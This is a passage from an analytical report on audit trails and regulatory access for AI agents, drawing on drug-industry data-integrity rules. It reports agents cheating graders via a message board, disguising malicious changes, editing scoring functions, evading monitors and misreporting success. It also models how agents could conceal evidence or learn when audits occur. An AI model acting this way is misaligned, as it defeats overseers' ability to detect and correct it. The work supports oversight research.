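A record can prevent harm only if somebody reads it and acts on it. OpenAI staff saw agents using a server as a message board two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and Able Laboratories' quality unit did not check the files that would have exposed the company's fraud. Agents can also produce far more text than an operator's staff could read. Drug regulators have faced a smaller version of this problem, and their rules specify who must read an audit trail and when.

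### What a drug maker reads before releasing a batch

The FDA compares audit-trail review to checking the cross-outs on a paper record. Whoever reviews a record should also review the trail of changes to it. In a laboratory, a second person checks each test record. If the trail shows that the analyst reprocessed a result twice, the reviewer can ask why. The quality unit must then review and approve all production and control records, including their audit trails, before the firm releases the batch.

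Some manufacturing records need review after each significant step, and the firm must review those records' audit trails just as often. If the regulations set no frequency, the firm chooses one based on how critical the data are, how they affect the product and how well the firm's controls protect them. The FDA suggests that logs of an instrument's status, communications and alerts may need only periodic review.

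MHRA distinguishes routine review from periodic audit. A routine reviewer checks whether one set of data is complete and whether anyone changed it without authorization. A periodic auditor asks broader questions, such as whether anyone asked the IT department for changes after the review. At Intas's Dehradun plant, an auditor who asked a similar question about the software vendor could have uncovered the changes that the audit trail didn't show.

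MHRA also wants reviewers to sign and date a statement of whether they found any problems. It does not expect firms to routinely examine all their data forensically, and it lets them leave events such as log-ons and keystrokes out of the review.

Firms can reduce the reading further through review by exception, in which reviewers read an exception report. MHRA defines this report as the output of a validated search tool that picks out predetermined kinds of abnormal data or actions. A laboratory's report might list every deleted file and every test that an analyst repeated after a failure. At Interpharm Praha, where staff deleted data and redrew peaks, the report could have included more than half of the 9,000 entries in the audit trail, and its length would have been a warning in itself.

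An AI operator could similarly list every blocked tool call and every email without a matching approval. But such a search finds only what somebody thought to define. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent labelled a malicious change "isolated diagnostics", so a search for suspicious labels would probably have missed it.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes an automated form of this approach, in which an AI model audits an agent's records only if a preliminary check flags them. In tests on two simulated groups of agents, this method detected as much as a full audit while using 82% and 86% fewer tokens. Each test had only ten attacks and ten harmless runs, too few to show how often the preliminary check would miss an attack.

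### The agent that "never told" Purolea

In October 2025, FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The firm told them it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make each product. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm had distributed drugs without process validation, which establishes whether a manufacturing process consistently makes a good product. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

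The FDA faulted Purolea for failing to check that the documents were accurate and met the manufacturing rules, not for using AI as such. It also found that the firm's quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The letter contains no criticism of the agent's logs. Purolea has stopped making drugs, but if it resumes and uses AI for this work, an authorized person from its quality unit must review and clear whatever the agent produces.

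A transcript could have shown whether the agent had failed to mention process validation, but it would not have excused the firm. Reading it would not have helped anyone who didn't already know the rule, because the problem was an omission. AI was only one of Purolea's problems. The firm had also released products without testing them for microbes, and an investigator saw insects and filth in the building.

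### When human review replaces testing

Europe's draft Annex 22 would let a manufacturer test an AI model less if a person makes the final decision. In that case, under clause 3.3, the description of the model's intended use should include the person's responsibility, and the firm should monitor the person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 calls for records of this work. The firm may also have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the firm has tested the model.

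Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, thinks monitoring the reviewers is the harder part, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. A firm could mix records with known errors into the reviewer's work. If the reviewer catches 45 out of 50, the firm has at least a rough measure of how reliable the review is.

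Even a careful reviewer can miss an error that is visible only when several records are compared. Bhandari advised a drug company that used AI to classify the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results, it found that the model had never rated a deviation at one site as high-risk. The model's training data came from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model relied on words such as "sterile" and gave a low or medium rating when they were absent.

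Groups of agents create a similar difficulty. An Australian government framework, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), notes that a group's planning is spread across many exchanges, so no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. Even if every log is legible, a reviewer might not understand what the group did.

### What random checks can find

An operator that can't read every record can read a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is bad, the chance that *n* independent checks find at least one bad record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

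| Share of bad records | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.8% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

The first row is realistic for some kinds of misconduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously evaded monitoring in about 2% of them and seriously misrepresented their success in about 2%. An operator with similar agents would probably discover each problem by reading 149 sessions. But 2% of 8,600 is 172 sessions, and a sample of 149 would contain only about three of them, so the operator would miss most of the cases.

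Sampling works much less well when misconduct is rare, as the other rows show. A single unauthorized transfer of customer data could do serious harm. If an operator ran 100,000 tasks and 0.01% of them involved such a transfer, there would be ten cases, and a sample of 300 tasks would probably include none of them.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every bad record. If the reviewer recognizes only a share *d*, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. In the experiment with altered agent logs described earlier, 37% of the alterations were recognized by at least two of three readers. With *d* at 37% and *p* at 0.1%, 300 checks have about a 10.5% chance of finding a bad record, and a 95% chance needs about 8,100 checks. If an agent makes its misconduct look completely normal, *d* is zero and no number of checks will find it.

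Agents sometimes make rule-breaking look normal. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested whether models would cheat to reach a measured goal, then examined their reports. Only 30% clearly explained the conflict, and more than a fifth described code that broke the specification as if it complied. A reviewer who read only those reports would have approved some of the bad code.

An operator can improve its chances of finding a bad run by checking risky runs more often. Suppose 100 of its 100,000 runs are bad, and 90 of those are among the 2,000 runs in which the agent used a password or deleted data. In that group 4.5% of the runs are bad, so 66 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. The other ten are among the remaining 98,000 runs, which look ordinary, and 300 checks there would have only a 3% chance of finding one. If the agents learn how the operator chooses which runs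 to check, they have a reason to keep their misconduct out of the risky group.

### How auditing can encourage concealment

Random checks can be useful even if they rarely find anything, because the risk of being caught may deter misconduct. In the standard economics of law enforcement, misconduct stops being worthwhile when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so inspections can be rare if the penalty is large enough. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines whether this applies to agents that can alter the evidence.

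In the model, an agent chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action. If it chooses the unauthorized one, it also decides how much to conceal, for example by rewriting its command history. The company that provides the agent commits in advance to the probability of each kind of audit, and the agent knows these probabilities. The provider also writes the agent's training objective, so it can set the penalty as high as it likes.

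A simplified version shows what follows. Let *g* be the gain from a violation, *c* the cost of concealing it, *q* the probability of an audit, *d* the chance that the audit detects the violation, and *S* the penalty. If the authorized action is worth zero, violating is worthwhile when:

g − c > q × d × S

Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty is 20. An audit detects an open violation 80% of the time, but the agent can reduce that to 20% by spending 3 on concealment.

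| Share of runs audited | Payoff from violating openly | Payoff from concealing | Best choice for the agent | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4 | 6.6 | Violate openly | 8% |
| 30% | 5.2 | 5.8 | Conceal | 6% |
| 100% | −6 | 3 | Conceal | 20% |

When the provider raises its audit rate from 10% to 30%, it catches this agent less often. An agent that stood to gain only 4 would violate at 10% but not at 30%. More auditing therefore deters some agents and leads others to hide their violations better. A provider that saw fewer violations after increasing its audits couldn't tell from the count alone how much of the fall came from better behaviour.

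In this example, a penalty of 1,000 would deter both agents if the provider audited just over 3.5% of runs. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent, but only if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn beforehand whether it faces an audit, and the provider can make the penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward.

If the first agent could give up 3 to erase all the evidence, it would gain 7 from a violation whatever the penalty. If it could instead give up 2 to learn whether its run would be audited, it could violate only in unaudited runs. It would gain from doing this unless the provider audited at least 80% of runs, whatever the penalty.

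When agents can erase evidence, the provider has to make concealment harder or violations less attractive. If an agent earned 8 for honestly reporting that it couldn't complete a task, it would prefer that to gaining 7 by committing a violation and erasing the evidence. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different model of how training shapes behaviour. In that model, penalizing detected cheating can replace open cheating with concealed cheating on tasks the AI isn't confident it can solve. Rewarding honest reports of failure, or withdrawing the reward for cheating, does not always have that effect.

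Gans and Holden apply their model to the Hugging Face incident. Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents expected disqualification if a grader caught them cheating, but they had little to lose, because stopping would also have earned them nothing. The grader was fixed in advance, so it was worth learning how it worked. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' known attempts to alter it, so Gans and Holden blame the incident on the small penalty and the predictable grader.

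The model may describe real agents less well than its arithmetic suggests. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a formal penalty may not change what an agent prefers, and that an agent may use none of its own resources to conceal evidence if it runs on the provider's computers. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the same incident, also finds that a more credible check gives agents a stronger incentive to tamper with evidence, but it rejects this as an argument against auditing.

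I think the most useful lesson for record design is to wait until a run is over before deciding at random whether to read its record. The operator can do this if it records every run outside the agent's reach. The agent then can't find out during the run whether its record will be read, because that hasn't been decided yet. A system that starts detailed logging only for selected runs loses this advantage, because an agent may notice the difference.

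Auditors need to choose some of the records they read independently of what the agent reports. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses an audit that concentrates on the factors a model says influenced its decision. In a hiring example, the model's best strategy is to report that no factor mattered, since any factor it admits to invites scrutiny. If the model is instead rewarded for each factor it reports, it can gain reward by naming factors that had no influence.

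### How well AI and human reviewers do

AI models already do much of the reading. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents that developers use internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own models.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested five models as auditors of agent transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of innocent runs, the best of them found nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides its abilities. Every auditor recognized one case in which OpenAI's o3 had edited its scoring function so that its work would always pass.

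These results may not carry over to an agent that is trying to deceive its reviewers. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing that instruction from its reasoning. The scores also measure agreement with human reviewers, so an AI that missed a deception would have counted as correct if the humans had missed it too. Hall and Thompson tried two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to review the logs. They suspect a different prompt would have worked.

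False alarms become a serious problem when misconduct is rare. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the study, gives a 98% detection rate for reward hacking. Suppose an auditor catches bad runs at that rate and also flags 5% of innocent ones. If 2% of 10,000 runs are bad, it catches 196 of the 200 and raises 490 false alarms. If only 0.1% are bad, it catches about ten and raises about 500 false alarms, so a person would have to read some 50 flagged transcripts for each real case. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not yet suitable where an operator must catch nearly every case.

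People still have to examine the flagged runs, and their time is limited. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models regulators that use AI to find violations by companies. It shows that partial investment in AI can create a backlog instead of deterring violations, and that the false-alarm rate then matters as much as the intensity of detection. Sending people only the suspicious cases can still help. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, this improved the detection rate by 15% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

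A second AI reviewer adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each misses 20% of violations independently, both miss only 4%, but if they miss the same ones, both miss 20%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives the example of a supplier's note with a planted instruction that stops an agent from flagging a bad invoice. An auditor from the same model family would tend to obey it too. The paper recommends using a model from a different vendor, fixed rules for checks such as matching invoices to orders, and a named person to sign the result. It analyzes how shared errors would arise but doesn't measure them. The concern is still credible, because METR had trouble with AI analysts adopting the attackers' viewpoint.

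Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from people, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces and logs. But Rein recommends treating transcripts as untrusted input, since an agent could write them to mislead readers.

Rein also links to OpenAI's account of an agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

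## Who may demand and inspect an agent's records?

Company staff, consultants and AI monitors can read an agent's records only if the operator lets them. When the operator is under suspicion, someone else needs a right to see the records. Section 704 of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has given drug inspectors such a right for decades.

### What a drug inspector may do

FDA investigators may enter a drug factory at any reasonable time after showing their credentials and handing over a written notice. They can bring the notice with them, so the company may get no warning. They may examine equipment, records, files and processes, and the manufacturing rules let them copy any record those rules require.

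A company that refuses entry to FDA inspectors commits a crime, and the agency can ask a court for a warrant. Congress added a stronger deterrent in 2012. If a factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, the law treats the drugs made there as adulterated, so the company can't legally sell them. If a factory's records show that one of its fifty batches should have failed, refusing to show them to inspectors puts all fifty at risk, when the company might otherwise lose only that one.

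The FDA usually inspects American factories without warning, but foreign factories often had weeks to prepare. In May 2025, the agency announced that it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

The FDA can also request a drug maker's records before an inspection or instead of one, at the company's expense. An inspector who has read a batch record in advance knows which analyst to question. But the company retrieves the files itself and has time to alter them, and a written request would not have produced the torn printouts in the Intas rubbish truck.

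### Europe's logging duty

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs only from "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The agent that emailed a customer's private information would probably not count as high-risk.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log must help people recognize risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific entries only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the developer must decide which tool calls and approvals to record. A log could plausibly satisfy Article 12 but lack a field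 that an auditor needs to decide whether the agent broke a rule.

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require the provider of a high-risk AI system and the organization using it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. A US drug maker must keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires, which means at least four years for tablets with a three-year shelf life.

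None of the three articles requires a log to be tamper-evident. A text file the operator can edit would seem to satisfy their wording.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed them. They now start in December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

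Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning for the authorities among the article's purposes. The article also protects evidence. Until a provider has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. In practice, the article covers few systems until the postponed rules that define high-risk systems take effect.

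### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and power most agents. Under Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers of models with "systemic risk" must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The Act's definition of a serious incident, given by DLA Piper (2025), includes deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

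Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents and information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and tell a developer to reduce a risk. A developer that refuses or gives a misleading answer faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request. The technology lawyer Barry Scannell understated the office's formal powers when he told MLex (2026) that it cannot restrict models from the European market. He made a stronger point that a restriction may make little difference if the model remains available on the internet.

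The Commission lacks two things that the FDA has. The Act's articles on general-purpose models give it no right to enter a developer's offices or search its computers. They also don't require developers to keep transcripts of agents' runs, so the Commission may ask for a transcript that the developer has already deleted, perhaps lawfully.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could matter as much as the requests. The government learned of Ranbaxy's false test dates from an insider, and an AI company's staff may likewise know of a deleted transcript that no outsider would think to request. The office has few people to follow up what it receives. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according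 to the headline of Pisonero Hernández's Agence Europe article, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

### Does the law cover a test that goes wrong?

The Commission's first major case may depend on whether the Act applies at all. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after their agents broke into outside systems. The office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Its questions to developers cover security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

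Bloomberg then reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8). As Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, quotes it, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Both companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but MLex reports that it is unclear how this exclusion applies when a model escapes a test meant to be contained.

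The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Apollo Research also argues that the Act can apply once a company releases a system to its own staff. On that reading, it would matter whether OpenAI's staff were already using the internal research model for ordinary work when the test began. If GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered a small share of the agents, was already on the market, the exemption would be less likely to cover its runs.

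Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment does not give enough legal certainty. Lagodinsky thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covers such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argues that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that has left its test environment.

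Uuk's reading fits the purpose of the exemption better, since an escaped agent can endanger many more outsiders than a contained experiment does. But the companies have a serious argument based on the wording, and a fine could depend on which reading is accepted. Drug law avoids much of this problem because its duties start before a drug goes on sale. A US company must notify the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, and must report serious, unexpected reactions during the trial, usually within 15 days.

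In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. They note that OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office.

### What American law requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on developers of "frontier" models, which they define by the computing power used in training. Only California's was in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

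All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), the deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell law enforcement or a public safety agency.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether the Hugging Face attack would count as a reportable incident. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, so they don't apply. The fourth requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must have done this outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk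 of catastrophe.

The test measured hacking skill and was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company, so that condition is arguably met. Deception was harder to judge in July, when the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

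One objection to incident-reporting laws is that a developer may need a full investigation to learn whether an incident must be reported, although the purpose of a report is to prompt one. Even when an incident is reportable, the report provides little evidence, since the laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

Illinois goes further than the other states. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with their own published safety framework. They must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). KPMG's comparison of the three laws lists no duty to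 keep logs of agents' actions.

| | FDA, over drug makers | European Commission, over general-purpose models | Illinois, over large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to premises | Yes, usually without warning in the US | No such power in the Act | None for state officials in KPMG's comparison |
| Access to records | Inspectors read and copy them on site, or request them in advance | Written requests, and access to the model | Incident reports, quarterly risk summaries and redacted audit reports |
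| Penalty for not complying | Prosecution, and the drugs become illegal to sell | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Duty to keep records of each run or batch | Yes | No | None in KPMG's comparison |
| Duty to make changes visible | Audit trails, though an outsider can't verify them independently | No | None in KPMG's comparison |

Congress had not passed a federal equivalent by early December 2026. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would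 also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

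The American laws would have done little to shorten the delay. If the effects were minor, the breach probably falls below the laws' thresholds for harm, and any report would have gone to an office in California rather than to Australia. A shorter deadline might not have helped either. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that Illinois's 72 hours start only when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. If OpenAI's staff recognized the breach in June and waited, a deadline for telling the victim would have removed most of the three-month delay. But if they recognized it only in September, OpenAI needed better monitoring, because a deadline would have made almost no difference.

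To find out which, an investigator would need OpenAI's security alerts and internal messages as well as the agent's transcript. The portal's own logs would not show when OpenAI noticed the breach. None of the American or European laws described here gives the Australian government a right to OpenAI's records.

The FDA faces the same difficulty with factories in India. It can inspect them largely because it can keep their drugs out of the United States. Australia could similarly make access to records a condition of selling AI services there, although a developer might prefer to leave a small market rather than comply.

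### What independent investigators would need

Two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, METR called on AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes what METR wants investigators to establish: what the agents did, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause in training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

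METR wants investigators to have complete transcripts, interview staff and run the models themselves. They should also be able to search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to see how often similar behaviour occurred and whether training rewarded it. Another test would be to remove part of the training data and check whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The team that examined the Hugging Face attack had much less access, since it couldn't run the main model and its terms excluded training.

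*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from possible causes and works out which records would test them. The approach comes from aviation, where investigators look beyond the pilot's error to supervision and company practice. In the email case, it could produce three explanations that could all be true. The harness may have failed to filter out a planted instruction, which is a fault in the system. The customer's file contained the instruction, which is part of the context. The model may have mistaken the instruction for the employee's request, which Ezell and colleagues call a cognitive error.

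An investigator would need the activity log to see what the model read and did, documentation of the system to see what the filter should have caught, and information about the mail tool to see what it allowed. Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a company should put in an incident report and what it should keep in case investigators ask. The company can then file a short report quickly, and investigators can still get the details if the company has kept them.

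Others want a permanent public body. In a 2017 lecture, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board" modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. The NTSB can enter an accident site, copy records and issue subpoenas. Pilots and manufacturers have less reason to stay silent because the NTSB looks for an accident's probable cause rather than for someone to punish, and courts may not admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

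An AI equivalent of the NTSB would start with worse evidence. Airliners must carry flight recorders built to a common standard, but AI operators largely decide for themselves what to log. The board could seize every record an operator had and still be unable to tell what the agent did.

### Objections to compulsory access

AI companies can object that transcripts reveal trade secrets, such as how they train and instruct their models. US law addresses the same concern for drug makers by making it a crime for FDA staff to reveal trade secrets they learn during an inspection. Illinois exempts incident reports and unredacted audit reports from its public-records law. But secrecy can go too far. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about developers' internal use of models, because the federal government may need that information for national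 security.

Personal data are a harder problem because an agent's log may contain the records of thousands of customers, and giving it to an investigator discloses them again. Selective disclosure, through Merkle trees or separate encryption keys, works for verifying one known email but works badly for finding out whether there were others, because the operator chooses what to reveal. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack left out most of the activity.

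Access can also create security risks. Transcripts of hacking tests may contain working attacks on unfixed software flaws, and every extra copy of a powerful model is another that someone could steal. Investigators could work on the developer's premises, but they would then depend on its staff and systems, as METR's team did. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer still dealing with an incident could send a simple notice first and a full report later. This would keep details of unfixed flaws out of early reports, but evidence could disappear before the full report arrives. To prevent this, the developer could be required to preserve its records from the day of the notice.

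The last objection is that companies will volunteer less information if disclosing an incident leads to an investigation. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, and a company that expects a fine may have its lawyers write a more guarded account next time. The Commission tries to reassure developers by stating in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Arnold and Llerena reply that the voluntary system already discourages companies from disclosing incidents, because those that do attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. A duty to report would apply to both. They also suggest letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports, which could help a regulator see trends but would not help a victim such as the Australian government.

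Arnold and Llerena warn that a badly designed reporting duty can reward ignorance. If a developer must report only what its risk assessments find, and no law sets how thorough those assessments must be, it has a reason to assess less. Similarly, if a regulator may inspect an operator's records but no rule sets which records must exist, the operator has a reason to log less. The FDA, by contrast, can cite a drug company for a missing test result even if nobody can show what the result was.

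## What would an agent's audit trail contain if it met the drug industry's standard?

A rule requiring records of agents' runs would have to define what those records contain. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that neither the EU AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, specifies a log for an agent's session. The drug regulators' nine ALCOA+ attributes could supply most of a specification, but several have to change when a model does the work instead of a person.

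### The nine attributes applied to an agent

| Attribute | What the record needs | Can operators do this today? | What changes from the drug rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The agent, model version, configuration and permissions, and the person responsible | Partly; many logs can't trace an action back to a person | The record names both a system and a person |
| Legible | Readable text for every call and result, with a way to search it | Yes for one run, poorly for a thousand agents | Software has to be able to search the record, because nobody can read it all |
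| Contemporaneous | An entry before and after each action that affects the outside world | Yes | A separate recorder writes the entry, not the one who acts |
| Original | The full input at each step, raw tool results and the full reasoning trace | Often not for reasoning, because some providers release only summaries | The provider may have to keep part of the record |
| Accurate | Tool results that match the records of outside services | Partly, where those services keep records | An exact copy of the reasoning may still give a false reason |
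| Complete | Failed, retried and abandoned runs, blocked calls and the work of sub-agents | Yes, but default settings leave out much of it | Operators have to account for every run as well as every entry |
| Consistent | One order of events, and shared identifiers across systems | Partly; shared identifiers are often optional | The record has to be consistent even if the agent's behaviour isn't |
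| Enduring | The log, and the model version needed to repeat the run | Yes for the log, often not for the model | Retention covers the model as well as the data |
| Available | Prompt access for an auditor, who chooses what to see | Technically yes, but few auditors have the right | Access extends to the model provider |

The audit trail would need to record more than the agent's name, because the same agent can behave differently with another model or other instructions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a list of required fields that includes the agent, the person who authorized the action, the data used and the outcome of the policy check, but not the model version. *Agentic process evidence* gives an example record for software changes that names the model, the harness and the agent. The trail would also need to include the agent's permissions. MHRA already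 expects drug companies to keep a history of each user's access rights, so that an inspector can tell what someone was able to do on a given day.

DnXT, which sells software for regulated drug data, says its audit trail marks each change made by an AI agent and ties it to a service account linked to a named administrator. The trail does not yet record the model version or connect the entries when one agent triggers another, and no regulator has endorsed the design. The administrator may know nothing about the task, so the record should name whoever assigned it.

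Drug regulators normally expect people to record their own work. MHRA makes an exception when stopping to write would compromise the product, such as during work in a sterile area. A second person may then record the work as it happens, and the record should identify both people. An agent's recorder does the same job, so each entry should identify both the recorder and the agent. MHRA also wants the person who did the work to countersign where possible. A model's countersignature would add little, because the model could check the entry only against the transcript.

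A provider's summary of a model's reasoning is not an original record, because a second model has chosen what to keep. MHRA has considered a similar problem in clinical trials. A sponsor that receives only summary statistics from an MRI scanner it does not control should document the risks and how it has reduced them. An AI operator could go further if the provider sent a hash of the full reasoning with each response. The operator would log the hash, and an auditor could later use it to check the provider's copy. This would work only if the provider kept the reasoning as long as the operator kept its log.

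Accuracy requires less of logged reasoning than of logged tool results, because a log of reasoning is accurate if it contains exactly what the model wrote, even if the model gave the wrong reason. DnXT's records include a field for the reason behind each change. If an agent fills it in, the software should label the entry as the agent's own statement.

Showing that a set of records is complete requires knowing how many there should be. The FDA suggests that laboratories issue numbered blank forms and account for each one afterwards, keeping spoiled forms with a written explanation for their replacement. An operator could likewise have a separate system number every run before it starts. If the system issued 500 numbers and the log contains 496 finished runs and three failures, one run is missing from the log.

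Gaps within a run are harder to interpret. Nian and colleagues point out that if a log contains no approval step, an auditor can't tell whether the step never happened or nobody recorded it. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase. DnXT checks daily for gaps longer than an hour, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in that time.

The records should also cover what staff did. The FDA treats an email authorizing a batch's release as a record it may inspect. For an agent, the equivalent would include messages in which staff approved, restarted or overruled a run.

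Consistency requires information about how an agent's steps depend on each other, as well as their order. According to Nian and colleagues, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer those dependencies. The recorder can't determine which part of the input influenced the model, but it can list which earlier results were in the input and which the harness had removed.

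Some investigations, such as Anthropic's into Mythos 5, need the model as well as the log. A drug company that can no longer maintain an old computer system may archive the records in a fixed form, but MHRA allows this only if the company also keeps the settings and every processing run needed to reconstruct the data. An operator can also preserve an agent's settings, but only the provider can preserve a hosted model.

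### An invented example: a failed test becomes a pass

A laboratory uses an agent to calculate test results. A tablet must contain at least 95.0% of the stated amount of a drug. The chromatograph produces a peak for the sample and another for a standard, a solution that contains a known amount of the drug. If the laboratory prepared both solutions to the same strength, the result is:

result = sample area ÷ standard area × 100

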